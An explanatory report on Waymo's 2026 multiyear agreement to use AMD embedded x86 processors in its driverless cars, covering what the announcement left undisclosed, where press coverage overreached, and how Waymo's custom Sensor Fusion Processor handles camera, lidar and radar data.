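# Waymo's agreement to use AMD processors in its driverless cars

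## Waymo, AMD and the computer in the car

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) designs processors for personal computers, servers and industrial machines. On 1 December 2026, the two companies announced a multiyear partnership to use AMD processors in the onboard computers of Waymo's cars, which turn sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration.

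### The service and its cars

Waymo grew out of the Google Self-Driving Car Project, which began in 2009. Passengers order a ride through an app, and an empty car picks them up. The service covered 11 US cities in August (SiliconANGLE, *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system*, 2026) and 15 at the time of the AMD announcement (Mitchell, *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute*, 2026).

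Waymo's latest company-wide ride count, also from August 2026, is roughly 500,000 paid rides a week from a fleet of about 4,000 vehicles. Both numbers come from Waymo, and no outside body has audited them, according to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*. California's Public Utilities Commission publishes ride data, which allows a partial check. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September, which makes 500,000 across all cities look plausible.

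The August figures work out to about 125 rides a week per car, or 18 a day. The onboard computer runs for longer than those rides last, because it also drives the car between passengers. From July to September, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard.

Waymo still had roughly 4,000 cars in October, when the news site Semafor reported that the company was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Semafor's report, which Stumpf (2026) relays in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites unnamed people familiar with the plans. Every car needs its own onboard computer, so reaching 20,000 cars would require at least 16,000 more computers in about 14 months.

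Outside money pays for much of this growth. Investors put in $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and Waymo announced a $5 billion loan in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Alphabet includes Waymo's results in its Other Bets division, which took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those totals include other ventures, so they give only a rough idea of Waymo's own finances.

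Most of the cars are Jaguar I-Paces, electric crossovers that Waymo modifies. The newer Ojai is a purpose-built vehicle from Zeekr, an arm of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo opened it to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco in August 2026, when the commercial fleet had around 300 of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is at an earlier stage. In July Waymo was driving a growing number of them autonomously with a human specialist aboard, as it does to validate the technology before removing the person.

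Waymo calls its self-driving system of sensors, onboard computer and software the Waymo Driver. The sixth generation began driverless operation in February 2026 and goes into the Ojai and the Ioniq 5. La Rocco notes in *Robotaxis* that the Jaguars run older generations and are staying in the fleet for now. On the August counts, about one car in thirteen was an Ojai with the newest hardware, so most of Waymo's service ran on earlier computer designs.

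### What the sensors measure

The sixth-generation sensor set has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, along with microphones on the outside of the car. Waymo (2024) gives the set's range as up to 500 metres. The fields of view overlap on purpose, because one kind of sensor often still works in conditions where another fails.

Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light or the lettering on a sign, but they need outside light. Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times the reflections to measure the distance to a surface, by day or night. Radar works similarly with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and keeps working in rain and snow. The microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

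Electrek counted 29 cameras and five lidars in the fifth generation. Waymo could drop more than half the cameras partly because each new one records more detail. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel image sensor and says that 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would have required more cameras for the same view. If all 13 cameras use it, one frame from each totals about 221 million pixels, so cutting the number of sensors did little to lighten the computer's load.

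### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a Waymo car is travelling at 30 miles an hour and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. Engineers usually divide the car's response into perception, prediction, planning and control.

The car's sensors supply its computer with numbers. A camera frame is a grid of brightness values, with no label on the part that shows a pedestrian. A lidar pulse reflects off the pedestrian's coat and returns about 167 billionths of a second after it left. Multiplying half that time by the speed of light gives a distance of 25 metres. The radar echo returns at a slightly different frequency, and the size of the change gives the speed at which the car and the pedestrian are approaching each other.

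Perception turns these numbers into a list of objects. The sensors sit at different points on the car, so the software first has to line up their readings, which engineers call sensor fusion. Neural networks, which are programs trained on examples instead of given hand-written rules, then pick out the objects. The output for this one might describe a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, just off the kerb, walking left at 1.4 metres a second.

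The software then predicts what the pedestrian will do over the next few seconds. It assigns a probability to each possible path, such as continuing across the road, stopping or stepping back. Those probabilities should be different for someone looking at a phone than for someone looking at the car.

In planning, the software generates courses the car could take and scores them for collision risk, legality and comfort. Swerving left might avoid the pedestrian but hit a cyclist. If braking firmly in the lane scores best, the control software converts that course into brake and steering commands. It then compares the car's measured speed with the planned speed and corrects the difference, which may be large on a wet road.

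By then new readings have arrived and the sequence runs again, many times a second. The method is workable largely because of this repetition. If the software first estimates that the pedestrian will probably stop, but the pedestrian keeps walking, it revises the estimate over the next few passes and the car brakes harder.

The software need not have separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. Mitchell's account of the AMD announcement leaves out prediction, which some engineers treat as part of perception or planning. Waymo says its design relies mainly on machine learning, and a single neural network can do more than one of these jobs.

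### Why the work happens in the car

Waymo's cars make driving decisions themselves rather than sending sensor readings to a data centre, even though a data centre has far more computing power than a car can carry. *A look under our trunk* (2026), a post by Waymo's engineering chief and the head of its computing team, describes a system that operates entirely on board and processes decisions within milliseconds.

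A car can't depend on a data centre for split-second driving decisions because the link to it is unreliable. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. A mobile network can often carry a message there and back in less time than that, but it sometimes takes much longer, and in a tunnel or an underground car park there may be no connection at all. Engineers call the delay between a sensor reading and the car's response latency. For driving, they need it to be short every time, not just on average, because a pedestrian may step out when the network is slow.

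The volume of data is a second obstacle. At ten frames a second and one byte per pixel (round assumptions, not Waymo's figures), the 221 million pixels above would produce about 18 gigabits a second from the cameras alone. A mobile connection typically sends tens of megabits a second, several hundred times less. Compression would close much of that gap, but it takes time and loses detail. A city may also have hundreds of these cars sharing the same network.

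Waymo's remote staff helped cars at 161,824 stops in California between July and September, about 4 for every 100 rides, according to Hubbard's figures. A car heading towards a pedestrian can't wait a few seconds for advice, as a stopped car can. Engineers use data centres mostly before the cars drive, to train the neural networks and test the software in simulation.

### The kinds of chip

No single type of processor is good at all of this, and the onboard computer contains several.

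A CPU, or central processing unit, is the main general-purpose processor in a laptop or server. It has a modest number of powerful cores, each of which can run a long series of varied instructions and select the next instruction based on the result of the last. This suits tasks with many conditions and exceptions, such as choosing which program runs next, handling a sensor that stops responding, or routing a block of data. Waymo's post lists orchestration, data movement and logging as the work its computer does outside machine learning.

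A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Chipmakers developed GPUs to colour the pixels in video games. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so they also run well on GPUs. A task gains little from a GPU if each step depends on the result of the one before.

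An accelerator is any hardware that takes one class of heavy work off the CPU. Examples include a GPU when it runs neural networks and a block of circuits that only decodes video.

An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip designed for a particular set of tasks. It can do them faster, or with less electricity, than a general-purpose chip, because all its circuitry serves those tasks. But an ASIC is slow and expensive to design, and hard to use for anything else. It therefore makes sense for a task that requires a lot of computation, rarely changes and is common to thousands of machines. Waymo has designed one to process the raw output of its cameras, lidars and radars.

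x86 is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a CPU can carry out. The main processors of both AMD and Intel use it, and it goes back to an Intel chip of 1978. Its chief rival, Arm, dominates in phones and is common in cars. Software has to be built for a particular instruction set, so moving it from x86 to Arm means at least rebuilding and retesting it. An x86 chip is therefore convenient for software that engineers wrote and tested on x86 workstations and servers.

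An embedded processor is sold to be built into another machine, such as a robot, a medical scanner or a car. Its cores may be the same as those in a desktop chip, but the buyer usually also gets a promise of supply for many years and a wider range of operating temperatures. Both matter for a car that stands in the Phoenix sun and needs spare parts long after the desktop version is no longer sold.

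Chipmakers often rate AI hardware in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. Waymo, for instance, rates its own ASICs at more than 1,000 TOPS. This is a peak rate, which a chip reaches only if every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Suppose a neural network needs one trillion operations for each frame and the car supplies 30 frames a second. That requires 30 TOPS, but if the units spend 70% of their time waiting for data from memory, the car needs a 100-TOPS chip. The rate also depends on the number format. Many chips can do twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and a seller may quote the higher rate. TOPS is useful as a first estimate of how large a neural network a chip can handle, but it is nearly worthless for judging a CPU, which mostly does work that the figure doesn't count.

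### What AMD sells

AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. Its best-known products are x86 CPUs, sold as Ryzen for personal computers and EPYC for servers. It also sells Radeon graphics processors and supplies the main chips in Sony's PlayStation and Microsoft's Xbox consoles. Its Instinct GPUs compete with Nvidia's in data centres, where they are used to train and run AI models. AMD (2025) introduced the Instinct MI350 series, along with plans for complete racks of equipment.

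Some of these products are already used in self-driving. AMD's *Advancing Open Autonomous Driving Perception at Scale* (2025) announced a project with the Autoware Foundation, which maintains open-source driving software, to train driving models on Instinct and Radeon Pro GPUs. Kodiak AI's driverless trucks carry EPYC processors, which are server chips, so a chip evidently doesn't need "embedded" in its name to be used in a vehicle. AMD says the processors are used to plan the truck's path and work out its position, among other things.

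The Waymo agreement concerns AMD's embedded business, run by Salil Raje, which sells to makers of industrial robots, medical equipment, telecoms gear, aircraft and cars. Its products include Ryzen Embedded and EPYC Embedded, x86 processors closely related to the chips in PCs and servers.

Most of the business came with Xilinx, a Californian chipmaker that AMD finished buying in February 2022. Xilinx introduced the first commercial FPGA in 1985. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose internal wiring the customer sets after manufacture and can later change. It is slower and uses more electricity than an ASIC designed for the same task, but it spares the customer the cost of designing a chip from scratch. FPGAs are good at taking in data from many sensors with precise, predictable timing, so they are used in driver-assistance cameras and lidars. Xilinx also developed chips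 that combine programmable logic with CPU cores that use Arm instructions. An AMD embedded chip may therefore be an x86 processor, an FPGA, or a combination of Arm cores and programmable logic.

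## What the two companies announced and what they left out

Waymo and AMD announced on 1 December that Waymo has chosen AMD's embedded computing technologies, including x86 processors, for key functions of its self-driving system as part of a multi-year partnership. An executive from each company added a statement of support. Some press coverage made claims that went well beyond the announcement.

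### What the wording covers

"Multiyear" implies more than a single purchase, but the companies gave neither a length nor a value for the agreement, according to *AMD与Waymo达成自动驾驶合作 股价上涨超7%* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The agreement could run for two years or ten. Embedded chips usually come with a promise of long supply anyway, so the multiyear term may give Waymo little more than any buyer of such chips would get.

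"Partnership" is an even vaguer term. Waymo may have committed to buy a minimum number of processors, or it may only have agreed on prices and engineering support for any it later decides to buy. The public wording fits both arrangements, though they are very different for AMD.

The products are "embedded computing technologies, including x86 processors", so x86 processors are the only category the companies have confirmed. Waymo probably uses others, since Mitchell reports that it uses "a range of" AMD embedded technologies. These could include FPGAs or AMD's chips that combine Arm cores with programmable logic, though an FPGA has a less obvious use in the newest cars because Waymo's own chip already processes the raw sensor data.

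Even the term "x86 processor" is imprecise, because many of these chips contain more than a CPU. The Ryzen AI Embedded P132a, which AMD (2026) sells for cars, also has a graphics processor (GPU). AMD estimates that it is up to 35% faster in a graphics test than an older embedded chip, the V2A46, with both set to 45 watts. Nothing links the P132a to Waymo, but if Waymo bought a chip of this type, it would get a GPU along with the CPU, even if its software didn't use the GPU.

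Some of the coverage refers to x86 "processor cores" instead of processors. A core is only part of a chip, so the phrase could also describe a custom chip with AMD cores, like the ones AMD designs for game consoles. More likely, the phrase is a loose term for ordinary processors.

The companies say the processors will support perception, planning and real-time vehicle control. Those tasks cover almost the whole sequence from reading the sensors to applying the brakes, and other chips in the computer share the work. A processor could support perception by running part of the perception software or merely by passing camera data to a neural-network chip. The list is so broad that it hardly defines AMD's role, although Faisal (2026), in *Waymo Taps AMD Chips to Power Its Robotaxi Fleet in Multiyear Deal*, writes that the announcement gives AMD "a defined job". Faisal also assigns sensor fusion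 to the AMD processors, but Waymo said in its August description of the computer that its own chip fuses raw sensor data.

The companies connect the agreement with Waymo's expansion to more vehicles, cities and driving environments, but they give no target for any of them. Semafor's report does not give AMD's share of the hardware, so its figure of 20,000 cars does not show the size of an AMD order.

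### The reasons the executives gave

Satish Jeyachandran, Waymo's vice president of engineering, says Waymo is working with AMD because the breadth of AMD's products "complements Waymo's proprietary technology and broader partner ecosystem" and because the partnership helps Waymo scale its technology efficiently.

Breadth can help a buyer. If a processor turns out to be too slow or too hot for the car, the same supplier may have another that runs the same software. Efficiency is harder to assess because Jeyachandran doesn't specify whether it means less electricity per mile, a cheaper computer or less engineering work for each new city.

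The statement also closely resembles one that Jeyachandran made in August about all of Waymo's hardware partners. In a post written with Daniel Rosenband, who leads Waymo's computing team, he described the partners' "world-class computing solutions" as a "powerful foundation" for efficient scaling. The December statement describes AMD as a "world-class computing solution provider" with "powerful building blocks", again for efficient scaling. This praise is general enough to fit a maker of memory chips, so it doesn't explain why Waymo chose AMD's processors over Intel's or an Arm design.

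*Waymo为其自动驾驶汽车平台选用x86 CPU等AMD嵌入式技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a slightly more specific reason. It quotes Waymo as saying that AMD's embedded products offer high performance and energy efficiency in real time. These are sensible criteria for a computer that has to respond quickly and runs off the car's battery. But without a measurement or a comparison with another supplier, Waymo's claims don't show how AMD won the business.

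AMD's Salil Raje mostly explains why AMD wants the business. He describes autonomous driving as one of the most transformative uses of "physical AI", AMD's term for systems that sense and act in the real world. AMD regularly uses the term in its marketing, including in an August statement about the Kodiak trucks by Wayne Lyons, who works on AMD's automotive market. Raje says AMD's processing power will help make travel safer and more accessible, but he doesn't identify a chip or explain how its processors would do this.

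### What is missing

The companies did not disclose:

- which chip models Waymo will use, so outsiders can't look up their speed, electricity use or list price
- what Waymo will pay, per chip or in total
- how many processors AMD will supply, or for how many cars
- how long the agreement lasts
- when cars with processors supplied under it will enter service
- whether the processors are for the Jaguar, the Ojai, the Ioniq 5 or some later vehicle
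- whether the agreement is exclusive

Jeyachandran mentioned other partners, so AMD probably doesn't supply the whole computer. It could still be the only supplier of CPUs, or Waymo could equally be buying CPUs from a second company to guard against shortages.

AMD is often much more specific. It named a product, a quantity and a start date in its agreements to supply data-centre GPUs to Meta, the owner of Facebook, and to the AI developer Anthropic. The quantities are in gigawatts of electrical power, which the industry uses to measure the size of large computing installations.

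| Customer | Product | Quantity | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Custom Instinct GPU based on the MI450 design | Up to 6 gigawatts | Shipments for the first gigawatt expected in the second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Instinct MI450 series GPUs | Up to 2 gigawatts | Deployment of the first gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
| Waymo | Embedded technologies, including x86 processors | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

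AMD also calls the Meta agreement "definitive", and in the Anthropic announcement AMD (2026) commits to investing up to $5 billion in its customer. The quantities are still maximums, since "up to 6 gigawatts" could technically mean one gigawatt. But investors can base estimates on them, and the Waymo announcement gives no comparable figures.

The size of the deals may explain part of the difference. Several gigawatts of GPUs would have a large effect on AMD's sales, while processors for a few thousand cars would not, so investors have less need for details of the Waymo deal. But AMD also disclosed more about Kodiak, another vehicle customer, naming both the processor line and its tasks.

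The secrecy therefore probably comes from Waymo, whose competitors would like to know what is in its computer. Waymo was similarly guarded in August, when it named its hardware partners but not the parts they supplied.

### What was new since August

In its August post, Waymo named seven partners: AMD, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, Sandisk, Socionext and TSMC. It introduced them with the phrase "a number of partners like", so the list may be incomplete.

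The main business of most of these companies gives a clue to what they do for Waymo. Micron and Samsung make memory chips, Sandisk makes flash storage, Socionext designs custom chips for other companies, and TSMC manufactures chips to its customers' designs. Nvidia is best known for GPUs. These are only clues, since Samsung, for example, also manufactures chips for other companies. AMD's role was one of the hardest to infer because it sells CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs, any of which a driverless car could use.

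Waymo had already named AMD as a partner, so the December announcement was modest news. It confirmed that AMD's role includes x86 processors and that the two companies expect to work together for several years. La Rocco seems right to describe the agreement as an expansion of Alphabet's work with selected suppliers, and not as a sign that Waymo is giving up its own chips.

### Whether AMD parts were already in the cars

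Waymo was probably already using AMD chips, though the companies haven't said so directly. Mitchell and Faisal both say, in the present tense, that Waymo "uses" a range of AMD embedded technologies. Their sentences are so similar that the wording almost certainly comes from the companies. In August the trade publication Just Auto reported that Waymo "continues to work with" AMD and the other six partners on components of its computing system. Waymo's August post also describes CPUs as part of the computer, so some company was already supplying them.

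Other accounts describe AMD's role as a future one. IT之家 reports that Waymo plans to equip its vehicle platform with AMD technologies, and La Rocco's headline translates as "Waymo to rely on AMD x86 processors too in future". Mitchell uses both the present and future tenses, writing that Waymo "uses" AMD technologies and that the processors "will support" its driving tasks.

These accounts are compatible if AMD parts were in some cars before December and the agreement extends their use to more cars or to a new computer. If so, the parts were most likely in the sixth-generation cars, because the August post was about Waymo's latest computer. But "work with" could also describe chips Waymo was still testing. Even if AMD parts were on the road in August, they may have been FPGAs, with the x86 processors still to come.

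If the x86 processors were already in Waymo's cars, the hardware may be the same as before, and the agreement is mainly a commercial change. If the processors are new, Waymo's engineers have to test the driving software on them before the cars carry passengers.

### Where the coverage went too far

*AMD processzorokra vált a Waymo önvezető rendszere* ("Waymo's self-driving system switches to AMD processors"), a 2026 Hungarian report from HardverFokusz.hu, implies in its headline that Waymo is replacing something. The companies don't mention a replacement. AMD was already a partner, and Jeyachandran says its products complement Waymo's own technology and that of other suppliers. According to the Hungarian report, Jeyachandran also called high-performance cores essential for expanding the service, but his published statement doesn't mention cores.

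Waymo may be making a narrower switch, replacing another company's CPUs with AMD's while keeping the rest of the computer. Intel, the other main supplier of x86 processors, is missing from the August list, which would fit an earlier change of supplier. This is weak evidence because the list may be incomplete.

Faisal makes a different mistake in claiming that AMD is now "inside the computer of every Waymo robotaxi". Earlier in the same article, Faisal notes that the companies didn't disclose how many vehicles the agreement covers. La Rocco leaves open whether the processors are meant for all of Waymo's vehicle types.

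The make-up of the fleet is another reason to doubt that every car had AMD parts on the day of the announcement. Most of the cars are Jaguars with older computers, and Waymo could not have refitted thousands of cars overnight, so those computers would have had to contain AMD parts already. They might, but neither company has said so.

There is also no evidence that AMD has replaced Nvidia. When Waymo presented its own chip in August, The Next Web pointed out that the company had dropped neither Nvidia nor AMD. 中财网's report on the December agreement also describes Waymo as using technology from Nvidia and other suppliers, though it doesn't identify the parts.

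AMD's and Nvidia's products could do different jobs in the car, with an x86 processor directing the work of the computer while an Nvidia GPU runs neural networks. They could also overlap, because Nvidia sells chips for cars that combine a GPU with Arm CPU cores. If Waymo had been using the CPU cores in such a chip, an AMD processor could take over their work and leave the GPU in place. Nvidia would then lose part of its role but keep Waymo as a customer. Waymo has also not disclosed which Nvidia parts it uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether anything like this has happened.

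## What Waymo's own chip does

The amount of work left for AMD's processors depends on the car's other chips. Waymo has described only one of these in detail, the Sensor Fusion Processor, an ASIC that turns the raw output of the cameras, lidars and radars into a compact description of the scene.

Waymo introduced the chip in its August post and referred readers to its talks at Hot Chips (2026), an annual conference on processor design. Waymo's Daniel Rosenband gave the keynote there on 24 August, and his colleagues Sabareesh Ravikumar and Pieter Kapsenberg then presented the chip. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers their presentation slide by slide. Its writer typed the account live and warns that it probably contains "quite a few misses", so any single number in it could be wrong.

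The chip is in the sixth-generation cars, which were still a small part of the fleet in August.

### The parts of the chip

Three kinds of circuit do most of the heavy computing. An image signal processor turns raw camera data into usable pictures, two GPUs process lidar and radar data, and a block called the carTPU runs neural networks. TPU stands for tensor processing unit (a tensor is an array of numbers), and Google also uses the name for its data-centre AI chips.

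Waymo designed the carTPU, the image signal processor and the circuits that receive and compress camera data. It bought the designs of the GPUs, the PCIe and Ethernet controllers and the wiring that connects the blocks from other companies. ServeTheHome does not name the designer of the GPUs. Waymo left out digital signal processors, which chip designers often use for radar, partly because programming them requires specialised skills.

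| Feature | Figure from the talk |
|---|---|
| Silicon area | 208 mm² |
| Power | Under 75 watts |
| carTPU speed, 8-bit integers | 160 TOPS |
| carTPU speed, 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 80 TFLOPS |
| carTPU on-chip memory | 64 MB |
| Bandwidth of the larger memory beside the chip | 273 GB a second |
| Link to the host processor | PCIe Gen5, 8 lanes |
| Network port | 25-gigabit Ethernet |

The silicon is about 14 millimetres on a side. TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process, which is not its newest. SiliconANGLE suggests that Waymo may have picked the older process because TSMC offers a version of it for vehicles.

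TFLOPS are trillions of operations a second on floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values than integers of the same length. The carTPU is half as fast on 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) as on 8-bit integers because they have twice as many bits. Waymo said at Hot Chips that it favours higher precision to preserve detail.

The host processor is the CPU that directs the rest of the computer. PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its accelerators, consists of parallel links called lanes. A Gen5 lane carries roughly 4 gigabytes a second in each direction, so the chip can send the host about 32 gigabytes a second.

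### From a camera frame to an embedding

Suppose the pedestrian from the earlier example steps off the kerb at night. The camera sends its frame to the chip row by row. The chip checks for sensor errors and writes the raw rows to memory. It also makes greyscale copies of the frame at different sizes, probably to help line it up with earlier frames.

In the raw frame from a typical camera sensor, each pixel records only red, green or blue, depending on the filter over it. The image signal processor estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. Ordinary methods can leave false colours and zip-like patterns along edges, so Waymo designed its own method.

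The chip then removes noise, the random speckle in a dark image. Because the speckle changes between frames while a pedestrian's coat stays the same, combining frames makes the coat stand out. In theory, averaging four frames halves random noise if the chip first corrects for movement between them. This takes longer than using a single frame. SiliconANGLE attributes this temporal denoising to AI models, but according to the talk, it happens in the image signal processor, before the frame reaches the carTPU's networks.

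The next output is an image pyramid, which holds the same picture at several sizes. If each level has half the width and half the height of the one before, a 17-megapixel image gives copies of about 4.3 megapixels, 1.1 megapixels and so on, and all the smaller copies together add only a third to the number of pixels. The chip stores the pyramid in YUV format, which separates brightness from colour, and compresses it before writing it to memory. The compression loses some detail, presumably too little to affect the neural networks.

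The chip can do each of these steps without waiting for a complete frame. It produces the pyramid a few hundred rows behind the sensor's read-out. Assuming a sensor with 3,400 rows that takes 30 milliseconds to read, a lag of 300 rows is a delay of less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 30 if the chip waited for the last row.

The chip then cuts patches from the pyramid at whatever scale a network needs. One network might get the whole street at low resolution, while another gets a full-resolution window around a distant traffic light. A window of 512 by 512 pixels is 1.5% of a 17-megapixel frame. The chip can also adjust a patch's brightness as if the camera had used a different exposure. That probably helps when a dark coat and a car's headlights are in the same picture.

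The patches then go to the carTPU, where a camera network extracts features from them and a fusion network combines the results with data from the other sensors. The output is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the scene. Another neural network, trained to use embeddings, can detect that someone is stepping into the road, along with their position and speed, from the pattern of the numbers rather than from any single one.

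Waymo measures the chip's latency from when the first pixel arrives to when the embedding comes out. The camera and radar networks do as much work in parallel as possible. The fusion network has a tighter deadline, probably because it can't finish until it receives their features.

### How much data the cameras produce

Waymo hasn't published the cameras' total data rate. The earlier estimate of 18 gigabits a second is based on the assumption that all 13 cameras use the 17-megapixel sensor Waymo described in February. That estimate is the low case below. The other two cases have more bits per pixel and more frames a second, and both settings are assumptions in all three cases.

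| Case | Bits per pixel | Frames a second | Gigabits a second | Gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 10 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Middle | 12 | 20 | 53 | 6.6 |
| High | 16 | 30 | 106 | 13.3 |

Verghese (2024), Waymo's director of sensor systems, wrote in *Lidar and Autonomous Cars* that the cars had to handle hundreds of millions of sensor readings a second. The low case of the estimate implies 2.2 billion pixels a second. Verghese's slides predate the sixth generation's driverless service, and Verghese may not have counted every pixel as a reading, so the slides don't contradict the estimate, but if anything they favour its lower end.

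In the middle case, the raw camera data would fill about a fifth of one chip's PCIe link. Waymo could therefore send all of it to the host processor, so limited bandwidth can't be the main reason for processing it on the chip. Processing the data after the transfer would be a bigger burden than sending it, because the host or another accelerator would have to demosaic, denoise and resize every frame, and each step reads and writes millions of pixels.

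An embedding is much smaller. Suppose it describes 10,000 positions around the car with 256 two-byte numbers each, and there are 20 embeddings a second. These invented figures give about 5 megabytes per embedding, or 100 megabytes a second, which is one sixty-fifth of the raw camera data in the middle case.

### What happens to radar and lidar data

Radar and lidar data mostly enter the chip through the same kind of connection as camera frames. The chip again checks for errors and writes the data to memory, but the two GPUs do the next stage of processing.

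A typical car radar sends out a signal whose frequency rises steadily. An echo from the pedestrian 25 metres away arrives 167 billionths of a second after the signal is sent. If the frequency rises by 10 megahertz every microsecond, the radar is by then transmitting about 1.67 megahertz above the echo's frequency. A nearer object would produce a smaller difference, so the radar can use the difference to calculate the distance.

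Real echoes come from many objects at once and overlap. The GPUs separate them with the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a method that finds the frequencies in a signal. A first FFT sorts the echoes by distance. A second compares a series of signals to find each object's speed towards or away from the car, and a third compares the readings of several antennas to find its direction. The result is a three-dimensional grid in which a strong value might indicate an object 25 metres away, slightly to the right and approaching at 13 metres a second. FFTs apply the same arithmetic to many numbers, which suits a GPU.

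Lidar produces a point cloud, a set of measured positions on the surfaces around the car. The GPUs can turn it into flat images that are easier for a neural network to use, including a view from the car and a view from above. Besides distance, these images can record the strength of each reflection and how much the returning pulse has stretched. A weak, stretched pulse often comes from fog or road spray, so these measurements can help the software avoid braking for either one.

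ServeTheHome's live account of the talk lists separate carTPU networks for cameras and radar but none for lidar. The talk showed lidar data reaching the fusion stage in some form, along with camera and radar data. The GPU's lidar images may go straight into the fusion network, or the account may omit a step.

Some radar and lidar data bypasses the GPUs and the carTPU and travels over Ethernet to the host processor. Waymo says it does this to keep traffic away from the busy parts of the chip. The host may process the data, pass it to another accelerator or just record it. Even with Waymo's custom chip, the bought processors therefore still handle some of the sensor data.

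### How the carTPU keeps to a schedule

The time a CPU takes to finish a given task varies. It keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory it can read in a few clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. If the data it needs isn't there, it may wait hundreds of cycles for main memory. Programs also contain branches, where the next instruction depends on an earlier result. The CPU predicts which way the program will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong.

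Both methods make CPUs faster on average. But the same program could take 8 milliseconds on one frame and 12 on the next, and the designers of a driverless car have to allow for the slower time.

The carTPU's main computing units have no caches and no branches. Each instruction starts about a thousand cycles of work on arrays of fixed size. A network layer that multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a 1,000-by-1,000 table always needs a million multiplications, whether the street is empty or crowded, so engineers can calculate in advance how long it will take.

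The compiler, the software that translates a neural network into instructions for the chip, does much of the planning. Waymo's compiler translates the whole network in advance into one large program. It divides the work among the carTPU's processing elements so that the pieces fit in their local memory, and it schedules data transfers between the elements. Each element has 2 megabytes of memory, and the 64-megabyte total is consistent with two cores of 16 elements each. Small CPU cores in the carTPU's control section use RISC-V, an open instruction set that competes with x86 and Arm.

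The local memory is important because memory outside the chip is too slow to keep the carTPU busy. ServeTheHome gives the carTPU's external bandwidth as 160 gigabytes a second. Suppose each weight, a number the network has learned, takes up one byte and requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If the carTPU fetched every weight from outside and used it only once, it would reach 0.32 TOPS, or 0.2% of its peak.

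Data centres reduce this problem by handling many users' requests in one batch, so the chip fetches each weight once for the whole batch. A car has only one scene to process, and waiting to batch several frames would delay its response. But image networks reuse weights across different parts of a picture, so the carTPU's real speed should be far above 0.32 TOPS. Waymo argued at Hot Chips that measured speed matters more than peak TOPS. Its slide gave only relative speeds, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the 160 TOPS the chip achieves.

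Fixed sizes also waste some work, since a network with room for 200 objects may do the calculations for all 200 when only five are in view. The schedule can also slip, because a processing element has to wait if its data hasn't arrived. The GPUs and the image signal processor use the same external memory, so heavy radar traffic could in principle delay a camera network. Although each calculation takes a predictable amount of time, the time for the whole path depends on how well Waymo has planned the data transfers.

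### Why the TOPS figures don't add up

Waymo says in the August post that "these ASICs alone" deliver more than 1,000 TOPS, but at Hot Chips it gave a figure of 160 TOPS for the carTPU. SiliconANGLE reports that each car has two of the ASICs. At 160 TOPS each, two would provide 320 TOPS, and it would take seven to exceed 1,000.

News reports differ on whether the larger figure, 1,000 TOPS, describes one chip or several. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo unveils 5-nm ASIC for autonomous driving system* assigns it all to one chip, which would be more than six times the rate from the talk. TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis* (2026) treats it as the total for several chips, which fits Waymo's use of the plural.

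Each car may have more than two ASICs. Waymo's post doesn't give a number. It compares the computer to "two independent engines", either of which can take over from the other, and SiliconANGLE may have assumed that each engine has one ASIC. If each engine had four, the total would be 1,280 TOPS. The eight chips would draw up to 600 watts, and they would need 64 PCIe lanes if each had its own full link to a host.

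Waymo may also have used a different number format. If the carTPU, like many AI chips, is twice as fast on 4-bit numbers, it would reach 320 TOPS. ServeTheHome describes the 160 TOPS figure as "INT8 by INT8", meaning that each multiplication uses two 8-bit integers. Chipmakers use such wording when a chip also supports other combinations. Still, a 4-bit headline figure would be a little surprising, given the preference for higher precision expressed in the talk.

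Sparsity is another common way to reach a higher figure. Many weights in a neural network are zero or close to it, and some chips can skip a fixed share of them. Sellers often count the skipped operations, which typically doubles the advertised rate. The sparse-data hardware mentioned in the talk collects scattered values from memory, which helps with mostly empty lidar scenes. Its presence doesn't show that the carTPU can skip zero weights.

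| Way of counting | TOPS per chip | Chips needed to pass 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers, as in the talk | 160 | 7 |
| 4-bit integers, if twice as fast | 320 | 4 |
| 8-bit integers with skipped zeros, if twice as fast | 320 | 4 |
| 4-bit integers with skipped zeros, if four times as fast | 640 | 2 |

Two chips would be enough only if the carTPU had both features and Waymo counted both.

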